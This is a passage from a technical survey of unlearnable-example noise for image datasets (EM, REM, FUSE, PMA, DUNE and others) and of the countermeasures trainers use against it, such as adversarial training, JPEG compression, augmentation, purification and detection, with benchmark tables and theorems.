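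The next table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images when the noise budget is 8/255. The last two columns differ in the training budget that REM is designed for.

| Training budget | Clean (%) | EM (%) | TAP (%) | NTGA (%) | REM, prepared for 2/255 (%) | REM, prepared for 4/255 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 | 16.27 | 20.60 | 27.09 |
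| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 | 41.53 | 22.60 | 28.21 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 | 85.13 | 25.41 | 30.69 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 89.55 | 89.41 | 46.18 | 35.80 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 | 88.96 | 75.14 | 48.16 |

A network adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255 keeps 99% of its above-chance accuracy on data protected by EM, and 48% on data protected by REM prepared for that budget. If REM is prepared for only 2/255, the network keeps 82%. Preparing REM for stronger adversarial training also makes it less effective against ordinary training. Ordinary training reached 15.18% accuracy when REM was prepared for no adversarial training, and 27.09% when it was prepared for 4/255.

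TAP fails against adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 1/255, which lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even training this mild apparently keeps the network from relying on TAP's faint wrong-class features.

The trainer can also get around REM by changing the network. With noise generated on a ResNet-18 and a training budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 scored 40.65% and a VGG-16 scored 65.23%, but a DenseNet-121 scored 81.48%, close to the 83.27% it reached on clean data.

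Partial protection is even weaker. When Fu and colleagues protected 80% of CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 4/255 on the full dataset reached 88.09% accuracy, compared with 79.41% when training on only the clean 20%. The protected images therefore improved accuracy by nearly nine points, although they would have severely reduced it if the whole dataset had carried the noise.

### How the two budgets relate

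Raising the training budget further poses a simpler problem for REM. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) trained on CIFAR-10 images with a noise budget of 8/255 and tried adversarial training budgets up to 16/255. They did not use the usual random crops and flips.

| Training budget | EM (%) | REM (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.09 | 25.30 |
| 2/255 | 10.13 | 28.50 |
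| 3/255 | 18.64 | 33.74 |
| 4/255 | 69.92 | 46.01 |
| 6/255 | 76.53 | 76.69 |
| 8/255 | 72.13 | 72.19 |
| 12/255 | 67.23 | 63.16 |
| 16/255 | 61.70 | 53.34 |

At a radius of 6/255, REM no longer protects better than EM. Accuracy falls for both at larger radii, probably because adversarial training itself then lowers accuracy more. EM still protects at larger radii here than in the experiments of Fu and colleagues, where accuracy had already reached 71.43% at 2/255, so the crops and flips probably contribute a good deal to the trainer's success.

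Zhu, Yu and Gao also prove some conditions under which a shortcut can survive adversarial training. They ask when one linear rule can still label every protected image correctly, whatever change the trainer makes within the training budget. Their first theorem covers $N$ images in $C$ classes, each with $d$ pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. If

$$e^{-d\rho^2/8}+e^{-d/50}\le\frac{1}{2NC}$$

then some class-wise noise with a budget of at most $4\rho$ keeps such a rule intact.

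They use this result to explain why a training budget of 2/255 failed against noise at 8/255, four times as much. But CIFAR-10 does not meet the theorem's condition at that budget. It has 50,000 images, ten classes and 3,072 pixel values per image, so the training budget $\rho$ would have to be at least 48/255, and the theorem would then allow clearly visible noise of up to about 193/255. Larger images lower the required budget, but even the full ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels needs about 9/255, which allows noise of about 35/255. The factor of four agrees with the experiment, but the theorem does not prove it at the budgets people use.

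The second theorem is more useful in practice. Suppose class-wise noise moves every pixel value up or down by $\gamma$, and a linear rule built from these patterns labels every protected image correctly. To keep the rule correct under adversarial training with a budget of $\rho$, the protector only has to move each value a further $\rho$ in the same direction, for a total budget of $\gamma+\rho$. This is enough because the trainer can remove at most $\rho$ of the noise from each value.

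On CIFAR-10, random patterns with $\gamma=8/255$ nearly meet this condition, since the linear rule correctly labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 training images. Noise at 16/255 should therefore leave a strong shortcut even when the training budget is 8/255. The REM results at those budgets are consistent with this, as accuracy was 36.37%, compared with 84.79% on clean data. However, a slight blur before adversarial training raised accuracy with REM to about 68%.

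A third theorem gives a minimum size for the noise. It uses the hinge loss, which penalises a classifier unless it scores the correct class above the others by a clear margin. Suppose every linear classifier has an average loss of at least $\mu_1$ on the clean images, while one with limited weights has an average loss of at most $\mu_2<\mu_1$ on the protected images. Then some of the noise must be at least $\mu_1/(2\mu_2(C-1))$ in size.

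These theorems concern linear shortcuts, not the accuracy of a deep network. A network may learn other features even when a linear shortcut is available, and noise can protect images without one. A linear model fitted only 78.49% of CIFAR-10 images protected with REM, yet REM was the stronger protection at a training budget of 4/255. The only guarantee for the trainer is still from Tao and colleagues, and it requires a training budget at least as large as the noise budget and a low worst-case loss on new protected images. In cases that neither the theorems nor this guarantee covers, the outcome depends on the noise, the network and the rest of the training recipe.

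### Making noise with an adversarially trained surrogate

In 2024, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, rearranged REM's objective into a min-max-min problem with two stages. The first stage finds noise that lowers the surrogate's ordinary loss, with no adversarial search:

$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f'(x_i+\delta;\theta),y_i)$$

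The second stage trains the surrogate adversarially on the protected images and adds a penalty for confident predictions on the clean ones:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\left[\max_{\|a_i\|_\infty\le\rho'}L(f'(x_i+\delta_i+a_i;\theta),y_i)+\frac1C\sum_{k=1}^{C}\left(f'_k(x_i;\theta)-\frac1C\right)^2\right]$$

Here $f'_k$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to class $k$. The penalty is zero when the surrogate gives every class the same probability. With ten classes its maximum is 0.09, while the standard classification loss for a uniform prediction is about 2.3. The penalty therefore probably matters most late in training, when the noise has already made the classification loss small.

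Fang and colleagues argue that REM's surrogate isn't robust and that REM is fundamentally close to EM. That explanation is doubtful because REM's published procedure also trains the surrogate on adversarially altered images. The clearer differences are the simpler way of making the noise and the penalty on clean predictions. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) supports the broader idea that a robust surrogate matters more than robust noise. Its method trains the noise against random changes instead of worst-case ones, which avoids the search that takes REM the most computation.

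The new objective works better than REM. With a noise budget of 8/255 and a training budget of 4/255, it lowered a ResNet-18's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 23.12%, compared with 48.16% for REM. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 23.00% compared with 27.35% for REM. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, accuracy was 31.64% compared with 41.66% for REM. An accuracy of 31.64% is still far above the 1% expected from guessing, but it is less than half of what adversarial training achieves on clean images from that subset.

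Protection remained weak against DenseNet-121, which reached 72.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the noise was made on a ResNet-18. Making the noise on DenseNet-121 itself lowered this to 58.66%. Surrogate mismatch therefore accounts for about 14 of the 49 points that a trainer gains by switching from ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121, and the other 35 come from DenseNet-121's own resistance to the noise. On CIFAR-100, a VGG-16 reached 55.05%, close to its clean score of 57.46%. A trainer willing to try several networks could still recover much of the lost accuracy.

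The main experiments also stop at a training budget of 4/255, the budget for which Fang and colleagues prepared their noise. Because REM declines sharply between 4/255 and 6/255, the next larger budget is the most important one to test.

### Newer noise

Some later methods reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained models without preventing useful learning. In 2026, Liu, Chen and Zhang tested four training budgets on CIFAR-10, using noise generated with a linear surrogate.

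| Training budget | Clean (%) | Linear-surrogate noise (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2/255 | 88.31 | 78.15 |
| 4/255 | 86.41 | 83.36 |
| 8/255 | 80.59 | 79.25 |
| 16/255 | 60.15 | 58.23 |

The trainer's best result is 83.36%, nearly nine points below the 92.11% that ordinary training reaches on clean data. Adversarial training itself accounts for about six of those points, and the noise accounts for about three.

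*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* reports that adversarial training on images with its noise reached 74.5% accuracy, which it describes as 21.5% lower than training on the original images and largely unusable. This implies a clean accuracy of about 96%, which looks like a result from ordinary training. If so, part of the gap comes from adversarial training itself, which usually lowers accuracy even without the noise. A model with 74.5% accuracy on ten classes could still be useful.

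Zhu and colleagues report that MI-UE, their method for lowering mutual information, remains stronger than earlier noise under adversarial training. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine faint noise with a separate shift in the brightness of each colour channel. They limit the colour shift by how similar the image looks to the original, rather than by a fixed change per pixel. Adversarial training with the usual budget of 8/255 may therefore not cover the whole change, in which case the guarantee from Tao and colleagues no longer applies.

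Wang and colleagues say that REM defeated adversarial training, and they treat compression and purification, which uses a generative model to clean the images, as the stronger threats now. This overstates REM's success, since a modest increase in the training budget removed its advantage. Their focus on compression and purification is still reasonable, because adversarial training takes a lot of compute and other countermeasures often recover more accuracy.

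### When the cost is worth paying

Adversarial training is useful to a trainer who does not know how the protector made the noise, because it works about equally well against most kinds. Zhu, Yu and Gao tested several countermeasures against eight kinds of noise on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training reached between 81.06% and 85.78% accuracy on seven of them. UEraser, which trains on the hardest augmented images, did better on some but fell to 47.46% on loss-maximising noise. The eighth kind, EntF, was designed specifically to disrupt adversarial training. Accuracy on EntF was 83.10% with ordinary training and 73.61% with adversarial training.

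The trainer also needs some clean, labelled test images to choose a training budget. Images held back from a protected dataset contain the same shortcut, so a model can score almost perfectly on them and still fail on ordinary photographs. With a few hundred clean images, the trainer could try several budgets, each requiring a full training run, and find, for example, that 6/255 works against REM when 4/255 does not.

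Adversarial training is practical on small images, where a low perturbation budget may be enough. It is harder to justify for larger images and models. At 4/255, it lowers accuracy on the clean ImageNet subset by 14 points, and the loss was about twice as large for the vision-language model in the MMGuard experiments. For segmentation, JPEG compression recovered more of the performance that UnSeg had removed than adversarial training did. A trainer would therefore do better to try countermeasures that need less compute first, and keep adversarial training for small models and for noise that survives those countermeasures.

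Liu, Chen and Zhang argue that forcing the trainer to spend so much computation is already a practical success for the protector. That is fair for their own noise, which is quick to generate, but harder to defend for REM, where the protector spends more computation than the trainer needs to respond.

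## Changing the training data: augmentation, compression and added clean images

A trainer can also alter the images before or during training. Most training recipes already do this mildly, by randomly cropping and flipping each image to add variety. Other changes are meant to counter the noise. Qin and colleagues tested both kinds in APBench, and the next table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images. For comparison, the same network scores 94.32% after training on clean data with crops and flips alone.

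| Noise | Crops and flips only (%) | CutOut (%) | CutMix (%) | MixUp (%) | Greyscale (%) | JPEG (%) | UEraser-Max (%) | AVATAR (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepConfuse | 15.19 | 19.94 | 17.91 | 25.07 | 85.55 | 83.57 | 92.17 | 82.10 |
| EM | 20.78 | 18.79 | 22.28 | 31.14 | 92.03 | 80.72 | 93.61 | 75.62 |
| REM | 17.47 | 21.96 | 26.22 | 43.07 | 92.27 | 85.44 | 92.43 | 82.42 |
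| HYPO | 70.38 | 69.04 | 67.12 | 74.25 | 63.35 | 85.21 | 88.44 | 85.94 |
| NTGA | 22.76 | 13.78 | 12.91 | 20.59 | 70.41 | 68.72 | 86.78 | 86.22 |
| TAP | 6.27 | 9.88 | 14.21 | 15.46 | 11.01 | 84.08 | 79.05 | 87.75 |
| LSP | 13.06 | 14.96 | 17.69 | 18.77 | 64.70 | 80.14 | 92.83 | 76.90 |
| AR | 11.74 | 10.95 | 12.60 | 14.15 | 35.17 | 84.75 | 90.12 | 88.60 |
| OPS | 14.69 | 52.98 | 64.72 | 49.27 | 19.88 | 78.48 | 77.99 | 66.16 |

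### Why ordinary augmentation rarely helps

CutOut, CutMix and MixUp do little against most of this noise. Networks trained with any of the three reached at most 43.07% accuracy on every type of noise in the table except HYPO, which protects poorly anyway, and one-pixel shortcuts (OPS).

MixUp blends two images and their labels in the same proportion $\lambda$. A protected pair becomes

$$\tilde x=\lambda(x_1+\delta_1)+(1-\lambda)(x_2+\delta_2),\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2$$

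Suppose a linear rule $s$ recovers the label from the noise, so that $s(\delta_i)=y_i$. Then $s(\lambda\delta_1+(1-\lambda)\delta_2)=\tilde y$, so the blended noise still predicts the blended label exactly. CutMix preserves the link in a similar way, because the pasted piece includes its own noise along with its share of the label. CutOut blanks out one square and leaves the noise everywhere else.

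OPS differs because its whole signal sits in a single pixel. A blank square or a pasted piece sometimes covers that pixel, and the network then has to learn from the rest of the image.

APBench also includes a Gaussian blur, which seems to have no effect, but this is weak evidence about blurring in general. The listed standard deviation is 0.1, and if the unit is pixels, as is usual, each neighbouring pixel gets a weight of about $e^{-50}$, which leaves the images practically unchanged. Cai and colleagues smoothed protected images much more strongly by removing the upper half of the frequency range. This raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 13.54% to 54.16% with LSP and from 13.25% to 41.97% with GUE. EM rose only from 16.42% to 23.56%, which fits the earlier finding that most of its energy is in broad, smooth patterns.

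### Compression and greyscale

Image Shortcut Squeezing (ISS), a countermeasure from 2023, applies JPEG compression, greyscale conversion or a reduction in the number of colour levels before training.

JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Noise with a budget of 8/255 can change any of these strengths by at most 64, because the squared changes in a block add up to at most $64\times 8^2=64^2$. At quality 10, the setting in APBench, the standard table for brightness has steps of 130 or more for 45 of the 64 patterns. In a smooth part of the picture, those patterns have strengths close to zero, so JPEG rounds the noise in them to zero.

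JPEG rounds coarse patterns in smaller steps than fine ones, so noise in coarse patterns partly survives. LSP's patches are the same size as JPEG's blocks and typically shift a block's average value by about 6. At quality 10, JPEG stores the average brightness in steps of 10, so rounding distorts LSP's pattern without erasing it. When Qin and colleagues raised the typical shift from about 6 to about 8, accuracy with JPEG fell from 80.14% to 42.83%.

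Greyscale conversion removes noise that works through colour. Adding 8 to a pixel's red value and subtracting 4 from its green value clearly changes its colour, but with the usual weights it alters brightness by only $0.299\times 8-0.587\times 4\approx 0.04$. Greyscale brings accuracy with EM and REM to within about two points of the clean score. It fails on TAP, AR and OPS, whose patterns evidently remain in the brightness. Results also depend on the dataset. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, greyscale raised accuracy with EM to 65.66% but left REM, LSP and AR below 20%.

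JPEG compression works on a wider range of noise, but at quality 10 it also discards useful detail, and no network in the table exceeded 85.44% accuracy with it. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) similarly reports that compression improved accuracy by an average of 38% across four kinds of noise, including the paper's own.

### Training on the hardest version of each image

UEraser, also from 2023, changes the brightness and contrast of each image unevenly and shuffles its colour channels. The stronger version, UEraser-Max, makes five altered copies and trains on the one with the highest loss:

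$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{k=1,\dots,5} L(f(t_k(x_i+\delta_i);\theta),y_i)$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_5$ are random alterations. If the shortcut survives in one copy, the loss on that copy is low and the maximum passes over it. The network therefore trains mostly on copies where the shortcut is broken. Unlike adversarial training, UEraser can change pixels by far more than the noise budget without destroying the picture.

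UEraser-Max fails if none of its alterations breaks the noise. The clearest case is AUE, which makes EM noise under strong augmentations. Wang, Zhu and Gao found that UEraser-Max restored accuracy to 93.2% with Transferable UE but only to 72.8% with AUE. JPEG compression, which was not used to make AUE, restored accuracy with AUE to 84.9%.

Zhu, Yu and Gao combine adversarial noise with strong augmentation. They train a small two-layer network adversarially on the protected images, use it to compute adversarial noise for each image, and then train the real network on the noised images with the augmentations used in contrastive learning. Computing the noise with the small network is over three times as fast as with a ResNet-18. On images protected with EM, the added noise alone gave 10.72% accuracy, the augmentations alone 75.62%, and the two together 88.01%. Against loss-maximising protective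 noise, the combined method reached only 61.19%, compared with 84.36% for ISS.

Work on this kind of countermeasure continues, for example in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026).

### Removing the easiest linear features

Orthogonal Projection, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed in 2023, follows directly from the idea that the noise is a linear shortcut:

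1. Train a linear classifier on the protected images. It has one list of pixel weights per class, and these weights will largely pick out the noise.
2. Find a set of perpendicular directions, $Q$, that spans those lists.
3. Remove from every image whatever lies along those directions, then train the real network on the result:

$$x'=x-QQ^\top x$$

On CIFAR-10 this removes at most 10 of 3,072 dimensions, so most of the picture remains. The method should work only when a few directions contain the shortcut, and Cai and colleagues' tests support this. The next table shows their results for Orthogonal Projection, for the combined method of Zhu, Yu and Gao, and for D-VAE, a purification method. FUSE is Cai and colleagues' own noise, designed to survive such treatment.

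| Countermeasure | Clean (%) | EM (%) | LSP (%) | AR (%) | OPS (%) | FUSE (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Orthogonal Projection | 90.16 | 65.17 | 87.99 | 13.03 | 87.94 | 10.50 |
| Strong augmentation and adversarial noise | 92.76 | 88.01 | 64.34 | 80.20 | 78.83 | 25.07 |
| D-VAE | 93.29 | 91.42 | 91.20 | 91.77 | 88.95 | 12.23 |

Orthogonal Projection almost completely undoes LSP and OPS, which use nearly the same signal throughout a class. It does nothing against AR, the noise that a linear model could hardly fit. (In the second row, the EM and AR figures match those of Zhu, Yu and Gao exactly, so they are probably not a new test.)

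### Purification with generative models

A generative model learns what ordinary images look like, and a trainer can use one to rebuild each protected image without the noise. AVATAR does this with a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise step by step. It first adds random noise $z$ to the protected image,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step $t$ grows, and then runs the diffusion model backwards to recover a clean-looking picture. In APBench, AVATAR starts from step 60 of 1,000. With the standard schedule, the random noise then has a standard deviation of about 26 on the 0 to 255 scale, three times the protector's usual limit. The protective pattern is hard to make out under that much noise, but large shapes are still visible.

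AVATAR does worst on OPS, where one pixel can change by much more than the random noise. It does next worst on EM and LSP, whose smooth patterns may be harder to distinguish from real variations in colour. AVATAR also works on noise made for contrastive learning. In tests by Wang, Zhu and Gao, it raised SimCLR's accuracy to between 79.9% and 83.1% on five kinds of noise.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Qin and colleagues used an official pretrained diffusion model, and the official models for images of this size were trained on CIFAR-10 itself. A trainer who had such a model for a private collection would already have had access to similar clean images.

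D-VAE (2024) instead passes each image through an autoencoder that limits how much information gets through. It comes closest to a general countermeasure against the older noise, with accuracy between 88.95% and 91.77% on the four methods in the table above.

Purification also weakens protections against larger models. *DP^2-VL* (2026) protects private photographs from people who fine-tune vision-language models on them. JPEG compression removed part of that protection, and diffusion purification removed noticeably more. About 100 diffusion steps were enough, and stronger purification helped the trainer little, perhaps because it also distorted the people in the photographs.

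### No countermeasure wins everywhere

UEraser-Max gives the best result on seven of the nine kinds of noise in APBench. AVATAR does best on TAP, and JPEG does best on OPS by a narrow margin. The team that built APBench also invented UEraser. Zhu, Yu and Gao measured lower accuracy with UEraser than they did on several of the same kinds of noise, including 86.37% on EM and 78.39% on REM, though Zhu, Yu and Gao may have used a lighter version.

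A trainer who tried JPEG, UEraser-Max and AVATAR and kept the best model would reach at least 86.78% accuracy on eight of the nine protections and 78.48% on OPS, so no single method has to work every time. As with adversarial training, choosing the best model requires some clean test images. JPEG takes almost no computation, while UEraser-Max has to evaluate five copies of every image and AVATAR needs a suitable diffusion model.

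Protections hold up better on larger images. On APBench's 100-class ImageNet subset, clean training gives 72.44% accuracy, while UEraser-Max reached 44.07% against EM, 42.14% against REM and 63.28% against LSP. JPEG compression reached between 31.73% and 40.98%. Most of the other comparisons use CIFAR-10, so they probably overstate how much accuracy a trainer could recover from ordinary photographs.

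### Noise designed to survive

A protector can include the expected countermeasure when making the noise, as REM does with adversarial training. This is harder with JPEG because its rounding step has zero gradient almost everywhere, so the gradient can't be used to improve the noise. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* uses a smooth approximation of JPEG instead and reports substantially better resistance to actual JPEG compression.

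FUSE doesn't target one countermeasure. Cai and colleagues train a generator whose noise has to work even after they remove a random band of frequencies from the image. If $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into its frequencies, and $M$ is a mask that sets the chosen band to zero, the main loss is

$$L\Big(f\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(M\odot\mathcal F(x+\delta));\theta\big),y\Big)-H(\delta),\qquad H(\delta)=-\sum_{u,v}P(u,v)\log P(u,v)$$

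Here $P(u,v)$ is the share of the noise's energy at frequency $(u,v)$. The entropy $H$ is high when the energy is spread widely, so the generator can't put all of it into fine detail. Another loss makes the coarse part of a protected image produce the same predictions as the fine part.

FUSE held a ResNet-18 to 10.13% accuracy when a filter removed the finer half of the frequencies. Without FUSE's random masking, accuracy under the same filter was 57.35%, so the masking provides most of the resistance. Cai and colleagues also combined the filter with JPEG compression, and accuracy rose from 10.98% at quality 90 to 25.41% at quality 50 and 54.56% at quality 10. Clean images gave 82.24% at quality 10, so heavy compression still lets the trainer recover more than 60% of the accuracy above guessing that clean images provide.

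FUSE's results against D-VAE and Orthogonal Projection are much stronger than those of any earlier method, but they need an independent check. The same paper reports only 10.80% accuracy after adversarial training, and its clean score of 84.99% suggests a training budget of about 8/255. By the theorem of Tao and colleagues, this is possible only if the trained network also has a high worst-case loss on new protected images. Adversarial training would then have failed even on the protected data, a failure that no other noise with this budget has caused.

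DUNE, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, adds a colour shift to faint noise. They find a separate change in average red, green and blue for each class by trial and error with a swarm of candidate settings. JPEG keeps such averages better than fine detail, and a uniform shift looks nothing like the random noise that diffusion models remove. The faint noise and the colour shift both push an image towards the same wrong class, as judged by several pretrained networks. Wang and colleagues report that DUNE left trained networks with lower average accuracy than 12 earlier methods did under seven countermeasures. They also report that the protection held on four networks against two countermeasures designed with knowledge of DUNE.

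Other recent types of noise resist particular treatments, according to the teams that designed them. Liu, Chen and Zhang report strong resistance to JPEG for noise made with a linear surrogate. Li, Xu and colleagues found that BAIT withstands JPEG down to quality 20, and MTL-UE kept most of its effect at quality 10. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025), which protects pictures from people who personalise image generators, makes changes in a generator's compressed representation and reports resistance to diffusion purification.

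### Whether the trainer can tell

A trainer will use a countermeasure only if something seems wrong, and accuracy on held-out protected images does not reveal a problem. Zhu, Yu and Gao propose two detection tests that need no clean images.

One test is to train a simple two-layer network, which fits 57.33% of clean CIFAR-10 images but at least 97.52% when the dataset carries any of the six kinds of noise tested. A linear model is less reliable, because on CIFAR-100 it fits only 40.25% of images with REM noise, not far above the 31.71% for clean images.

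The other test adds or subtracts half the full brightness range at every pixel of the training images, then measures accuracy on held-back images without the shift. The shift destroys much of the picture but leaves the noise pattern in place. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was at most 49.08% after training on clean data and at least 97.85% after training on protected data. With an accuracy threshold of 70%, the test flagged datasets in which at least 60% of the images carried noise.

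Both tests apply to a whole dataset, and the threshold is reliable only if the clean task is fairly hard. A linear model can classify over 90% of clean handwritten digits, so an unprotected dataset that easy would look protected. Strong augmentations prevent the two-layer network from detecting the noise, but the trainer can leave them out during the test.

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, try to identify individual protected images in a mixed dataset. They use the fact that a network learns the shortcut sooner than it learns the pictures:

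1. Train a classifier briefly on a random half of the dataset.
2. Test it on the other half. Treat the images it gets wrong as clean, and give them a new label, so that "dog" becomes "clean dog".
3. Repeat with new random halves and twice as many classes. The new labels teach the network to put other clean dogs in the "clean dog" class too, which separates them from protected ones.
4. Once during the process, train on the remaining suspects alone and move back any set-aside images that the network now classifies correctly.
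5. Stop when fewer than 2% of the labels change.

The next table gives the average of the two error rates, for clean and for protected images, on CIFAR-10. Guessing would score 50%.

| Share protected | EM (%) | OPS (%) | LSP (%) | REM (%) | AR (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 11.4 | 7.1 | 40.0 | 46.2 | 49.0 |
| 40% | 7.9 | 5.4 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 41.5 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 14.5 | 36.9 |
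| 80% | 1.5 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 11.1 | 21.7 |

The method finds most protected images when they make up a large share of the training data, but it nearly fails on AR, and on LSP and REM when their share is small. If a large scraped collection contained only a few protected photographs, the method would probably miss them.

Detection lets the trainer purify only the suspect images. Yu, Zheng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the images protected. Accuracy averaged over the five kinds of noise was 87.47% without purification, 85.91% when they purified every image, and 90.61% when they purified only the detected images. With 60% protected, selective purification raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point over no purification, because the clean images already gave a good model.

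### Adding clean images

Even a small share of clean images prevents most noise from ruining a model. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reaches only 18.9% accuracy when every image carries AUE noise. Wang, Zhu and Gao measured 75.6% when 95% of the images were protected, which leaves 2,500 clean ones, 82.2% at 90% and 87.6% at 80%. SimCLR gained less from the 2,500 clean images, rising from 52.4% to 69.7%.

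The shortcut cannot lower the loss on images that don't contain it, so clean images in the training set still give the network a signal to learn from the content of the pictures.

A protector who wants to ruin the whole model will therefore usually fail, since few trainers rely on a single source. But many owners would be satisfied if their own images were useless to the trainer. Comparing the mixed model with one trained on the clean part alone, as before, shows how much of the possible gain the protected images provide:

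$$\text{share of gain}=\frac{A_{\text{mixed}}-A_{\text{clean part}}}{A_{\text{all clean}}-A_{\text{clean part}}}$$

$A$ is clean test accuracy after training on the mixed dataset, on its clean part alone, or on the full dataset without noise. A share of 0% means that the protected images added no accuracy, and 100% means that they added as much as clean images would have. The table gives this share for CIFAR-10 results from earlier sections.

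| Noise and training | Share protected | Clean part alone (%) | Mixed (%) | All clean (%) | Share of gain (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EM, from scratch | 80% | 84.30 | 86.85 | about 94 | about 26 |
| REM, adversarial training at 4/255 | 80% | 79.41 | 88.09 | 89.51 | 86 |
| BAIT, pretrained network | 90% | 67.57 | 71.88 | 84.10 | 26 |
| EM, pretrained network | 90% | 67.57 | 77.28 | 84.10 | 59 |
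| Transferable UE, pretrained network | 90% | 67.57 | 82.97 | 84.10 | 93 |

When the trainer starts from scratch, EM images are only about a quarter as useful for training as clean ones, although the model trained on the mix of clean and protected images still appears to perform well. UnSeg protected images about as well in segmentation. But if the trainer also uses adversarial training or a pretrained network, the protected images can be nearly as useful as clean ones. Protecting one's own images in a mixed dataset can therefore work, but only if the noise remains effective under the rest of the training recipe.

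Wang, Zhu and Gao did not train a model on only the clean part. Their 87.6% for AUE at 80% is about three points above the 84.30% that Huang and colleagues got from 10,000 clean images. This suggests that the result for AUE is similar to that for EM, though the two training recipes differ.

### Noise built for partial protection

*Beyond Full Poisoning* presents the Parameter Matching Attack (PMA), which it describes as the first method to lower performance by more than 30% when only part of the data carries noise. The protector picks a deliberately bad model in advance and designs the noise to steer training towards it:

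1. Collect extra clean images to stand in for the trainer's clean data.
2. Train a "destination" model on these and on the images to be protected, with random wrong labels on the latter.
3. Train a second model on the same extra images and on the protected images with their true labels.
4. After each training step, change the noise to bring the second model's weights closer to those of the destination model.

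If $\theta_t$ and $\theta^{\text{des}}_t$ are the two models' weights at step $t$, the noise minimises

$$\frac{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta^{\text{des}}_t\|^2}$$

The denominator keeps the measure useful late in training, when the steps are small. The next table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the protector does not know which clean images the trainer has. Training on clean data gives 94.2% accuracy.

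| Noise budget | 20% protected | 40% protected | 60% protected | 80% protected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8/255 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| 16/255 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 25/255 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

Accuracy falls by more than 30 points only when the noise is 25/255, about three times the usual limit, and at least 60% of the images carry it. With noise of 8/255, accuracy never falls by more than 3.3 points. The larger noise can change each pixel by about a tenth of the brightness range in either direction, so it is probably visible.

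PMA is still an advance at that budget. With 80% of the data protected, accuracy stayed between 86.4% and 93.8% under six older methods given the same budget and under CUDA with its own settings. PMA also remained effective against CutMix, MixUp and adversarial training, and Orthogonal Projection made the trainer's results worse. The main tests do not cover JPEG, UEraser or purification, which are the more obvious threats.

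Like PMA, the Bayes-error method described earlier can damage a model trained on mixed data, and it did so with half the data protected. In both cases the trainer can simply drop the protected images. *Beyond Full Poisoning* tests this remedy by training a separate model on each source and checking it on clean images. The model trained on the protected source did so badly that the test identified the source every time. The trainer then gets a good model from the remaining data, and the protector's images go unused.
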